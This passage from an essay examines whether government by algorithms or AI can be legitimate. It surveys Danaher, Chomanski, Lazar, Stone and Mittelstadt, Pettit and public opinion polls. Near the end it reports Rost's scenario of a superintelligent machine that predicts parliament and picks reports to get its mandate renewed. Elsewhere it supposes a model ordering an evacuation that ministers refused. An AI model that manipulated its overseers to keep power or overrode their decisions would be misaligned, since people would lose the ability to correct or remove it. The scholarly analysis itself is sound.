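3. This reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

He illustrates the second step with an Amazon warehouse. The company's software puts each item wherever there is space, rather than keeping books with books, and records its barcode. Workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. This may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a taxpayer who knows only that a program looks for likely tax evaders is in a similar position, and the government can take her money.

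Danaher argues that a government that treats people as moral equals when it coerces them must let them examine and criticise the factors behind its decisions, not just tell them a program's purpose. They needn't follow every calculation. Such scrutiny is still difficult because secrecy laws protect many systems, designers often can't explain the rules that a model has learned, and each program tends to depend on others. Even if a citizen understood the model that sets her tax, she might not understand the three systems that supply its data.

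A sceptic could say that the real threat comes from the programmers. Danaher replies that the programmers may not understand the finished system either. If they do understand it, citizens are subject to a small group of technical experts, which raises Estlund's problem again.

#### Why resistance is costly

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov has proposed resisting such systems politically and even sabotaging them. Danaher doubts that people could do this everywhere, since so much of ordinary life now produces data. He also thinks they would lose a lot by trying. An understaffed tax office that gave up its algorithms would catch fewer evaders and have less money for public services. In the jobseeker example, switching off the model would mean 48,000 fewer jobs a year.

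Algorithms may also make the process fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that they can protect minorities from officials' biases, and suspects that some opposition to them comes from members of the majority who benefit from those biases. Danaher is more cautious, because designers can build their own biases into a program. But if designers took care to reduce those biases, a citizen might have to choose between an official whose reasons she can follow and a program that treats her more fairly.

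#### Why accommodation is difficult

The alternative is to keep the algorithms and help people understand them. Human review can't do that if nobody understands the model, and if only specialists understand it, citizens and courts have to trust the specialists. Danaher also considers drugs or implants that improve people's thinking. These might bring ordinary citizens up to the level of experts, but they wouldn't let anyone follow a calculation with billions of pieces of data.

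He is more hopeful about combining the two. If the law allowed only algorithms that experts could understand, and technology raised everyone to the experts' level, citizens could benefit from algorithms without depending on an elite. But governments and companies might oppose such a law, the technology doesn't yet exist, and people would still have to study the systems.

Recording officials with cameras or phones, which its advocates call sousveillance, gives citizens evidence but doesn't explain a model's reasoning. Danaher therefore considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant. He compares this to chess played by teams of humans and computers, where teams did better when the human deferred to the computer, and strong players could be a disadvantage because they overruled it too often. Citizens might end up deferring to their assistants in the same way.

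Such assistants have become common since he wrote. A jobseeker can now ask a language model to explain a letter from the benefit office, and it might well spot an error like Robodebt's income averaging. But if a learned model made the decision, the assistant may have no access to that model and can offer only a plausible guess about the reasons for the decision.

### How much understanding legitimacy needs

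Chomanski (2022) thinks that this argument would be more plausible with a weaker first step. On this version, when people can't understand or take part in a decision, we have some reason to think it less legitimate, but other considerations may outweigh that reason. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and the model's record could count in its favour. The government would have to justify the loss of understanding, but it wouldn't automatically lose its right to rule.

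Chomanski argues that publishing the code wouldn't be enough. He imagines a city that must consult its residents before it changes a law. The city invites everyone to a meeting, but holds it somewhere they can reach only by helicopter. Similarly, a government can't claim that people are able to understand its algorithm if they would need an expensive technical education first.

Most people also have little reason to learn how a model works. Suppose that a woman would need 40 hours to understand the jobseeker model, that a better policy would be worth £5,000 to her, and that her efforts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing it about. Her expected gain from those 40 hours is 5p. Chomanski cites a similar problem with digital mapping tools that cities introduced to involve residents in planning. Participation didn't rise, probably because the tools took too much effort to learn for too little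 personal benefit.

The loss of clarity matters most when the algorithm mainly targets poor people and they are the least able to study it. Chomanski concludes that governments have a presumptive duty not to use algorithms to make decisions unless the people most affected can understand the basis for those decisions. But he also sees good reasons for governments to use algorithms as support, since human judgement has its own defects. He imagines a queen who judges criminal cases and is influenced by things unrelated to the evidence. An algorithm that made her verdicts more accurate could be worth some loss of clarity.

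In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads the government to violate the public's rights and its own obligations to the public. A minister who hides her reasons, for instance, may be breaking a duty to justify what she does. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such duties in the same way. Volkov therefore thinks that standards developed for human rulers apply to them with less force, and that critics need a new explanation of why rule by algorithm is illegitimate.

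A model probably can't owe anyone an explanation in the way a minister can, but people and institutions usually run the model, and they can owe one. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. A benefit office that uses a model it can't question may be failing in its duty to consider a claimant's case properly.

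A purely model-driven government might have no such office. Even then, the model wouldn't gain a right to command just because it had broken no duty. A flood that destroys a house breaks no duty either, but the owner isn't obliged to let the water in. The supporter would still have to explain why a jobseeker must obey the model, or why anyone may punish her for refusing.

### Authority that people can verify

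Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that power normally needs more than good aims. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures, such as applying known rules consistently and letting people challenge decisions, and they must have a right to use it. He says this right comes from authorisation by the people subject to the power, typically through democratic processes. The jobseeker model's record shows that it serves a good aim, but not that it meets the other two requirements.

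In Lazar's view, authorisation works only if people can tell that it exists and that those in power are keeping to its terms. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random by computer and keeps no record of their names. If a stranger claiming to be a constable tells a resident to pick up litter, the resident can't check the claim and has no reason to obey. The town has therefore failed to give its constables authority. He draws a similar conclusion about a government that acts well but in secret, because its citizens can't enforce the limits on it or know whether to withdraw their support.

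He also thinks that opaque rule makes a community less self-governing. Suppose a woman bases every decision on her horoscope and, by luck, everything goes well. She controls her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A country that follows a model it can't understand is in a similar position, except that it has ten years of evidence that following the model works. That evidence makes relying on the model reasonable, but it doesn't help citizens decide whether they agree with the reasons for its policies.

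Lazar allows an exception for overwhelming moral need. If a legitimate government were about to do something terrible, someone without authority might be justified in stopping it. A model might similarly be justified in ordering an evacuation that ministers had refused to order, if the evacuation were sure to save thousands of lives. The model would not thereby gain the right to make other policy, such as setting taxes.

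Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that rule by algorithm can be proper if it has justified aims, legitimate procedures and people with the authority to use it. A legislature could satisfy the last condition by authorising a model for a limited task, as long as it could check the results and withdraw its permission.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that automation can move power to people nobody authorised. When American courts began using the COMPAS risk scores, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial. The courts had legal authority over those decisions, but that authority didn't automatically extend to the company. Making the scores fairer wouldn't settle whether Northpointe should have had that influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt want governments to ask about legitimacy before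 fairness.

### A transparent and accurate model

Even if every citizen could see how the model reached each decision and confirm that it was accurate, the political ideals of equality and freedom from domination would still count against model-driven rule.

Thomas Christiano, a theorist of democracy, argues that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. A model that applies one published formula to everybody would partly meet this requirement. But when people disagree about the formula, Christiano thinks equal treatment also requires an equal say in choosing it. The disadvantaged minority could read why the model had put everyone on B and still have no way to argue for A.

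Sætra's reply, that everyone is equally excluded, has some merit. If no person controls the model, no citizen ranks above another, which isn't true in most countries. But people in a colony can also be equally excluded from power, and they still have a complaint even if their governor is fair. The comparison isn't exact, because a governor is a person who ranks above them, but it shows that equality among the ruled isn't enough when they have no say in how they are ruled.

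Losing the vote would matter even though each person in an election with a million voters has only a tiny chance of changing the result. Together, those voters can remove a government, and they would lose that power completely under a purely model-driven one.

The objection from domination comes from Philip Pettit. He defines a person as free only if no one has uncontrolled power to interfere in their life, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could change his mind. Pettit judges a government by whether citizens share effective control over it, so a ten-year record of good treatment isn't enough.

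It is harder to say who would dominate people if a simple model governed them. Domination normally requires someone who could choose to interfere, and the two percentages in the jobseeker example have no intentions. If a small group could rewrite the model's objective, that group would dominate everyone else. If nobody could change the objective, citizens might have no master, but they would still be bound by a decision they couldn't reverse.

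A more capable system could plausibly count as the master itself. Rost applies six tests to rule by a superintelligent machine, even one with a limited role. They cover legitimacy, accountability, domination, limits on scope, the resilience of institutions under stress, and whether people can correct the machine or shut it down. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might deal with scope and resilience, but he thinks people's inability to understand the machine's reasons, and its permanent advantage over them, require new political theory.

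Rost compares this case with central banks and constitutional courts, which also make important decisions without facing elections. A parliament can usually monitor a central bank, judge its performance and change its powers. That relationship could reverse if a machine could predict parliament's behaviour much better than parliament understood the machine. The machine might be able to identify exactly which report would persuade members to renew its mandate.

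He also expects separate safeguards to fail together, because all of them depend on people being able to recognise a bad decision. Suppose parliament, the courts and the auditors each miss 20% of a minister's serious mistakes, independently of one another. Only 0.8% of those mistakes would get past all three. If the same gap in understanding causes all three to miss the same mistakes, the figure rises to 20%, and adding a fourth reviewer with the same gap wouldn't lower it.

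This is a theoretical argument about a machine that doesn't exist, and people may develop better ways to check systems more capable than themselves. But Pettit's objection to the kind master applies once citizens can no longer contest or remove whoever governs them, whether or not the ruler is more capable than they are.

### What people say they would accept

Survey results are mixed on whether people want AI to govern. In a survey published in 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to people's data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of respondents in Britain were against. Support may reflect anger with politicians as much as confidence in AI, since the proposal would also have reduced the number of politicians.

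Americans' views on AI in government depend on the task. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, most thought AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country, but most would let it help look for fraud in benefit claims. Yet Michigan's agency did great harm by using software to find fraud, so the uses people accept most easily aren't necessarily the safest.

In an experiment with 572 people, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) compared people's views of decision-making by EU politicians, by AI alone and by both together. Participants considered the politicians' process the most open to citizens. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI in the quality of the process or its results, but tended to regard AI alone as illegitimate. Participants were reacting to descriptions, and people who had lived under such a system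 for ten years might answer differently.

People can also support an AI's rule once they have tried it, as most players did in DeepMind's investment game. But they played for small sums and could vote the rule out before the next game. A jobseeker under a purely model-driven government would have more to lose and couldn't vote the rule out.

Even unanimous approval wouldn't show that the model had a right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt call the public's belief that power is rightful "descriptive legitimacy", and warn that the belief can be mistaken. Their examples are Enron, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, which had good reputations until their misconduct became public. People might likewise approve of the jobseeker model because they don't know that the minority does badly on scheme B. Telling them could change their opinion, but the minority was being harmed before anyone knew about it.

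Stone and Mittelstadt argue that mistaken approval is especially likely with automated systems. People rarely reconsider institutions they use every day, decisions based on large amounts of data look objective, and companies often keep the details secret. The model's approval rating could therefore rise simply because jobseekers had got used to its letters.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as the public's recognition that power is rightful. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could fail to win it. Social media gave many more people a way to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a few companies should control what everyone sees. He wants AI systems to earn recognition by taking their rules from institutions that people already regard as authoritative, giving reasons in familiar terms, and offering a real chance to challenge decisions.

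Public recognition has practical value, because people cooperate more readily with a government they consider rightful. It also gives critics some leverage, since a government that fears losing support may have to change. But a government could win approval with polite letters and clear explanations while still denying people any control. Abiri makes a similar point about technology companies' court-like appeal boards, which can make a company's decisions less arbitrary without justifying how much power the company has.

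A vote to adopt the model would be better evidence of a right to rule than a survey, because voters would be granting it power. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation for this reason. They also consider consent, which often fails because people can't avoid or understand these systems. But if a referendum produced the same 51% as the European survey, the other 49% would have to live under the model too. In an ordinary election, the losing side can try to persuade others and win next time. The 49% would need the same chance to remove the model, and a working government to replace it.
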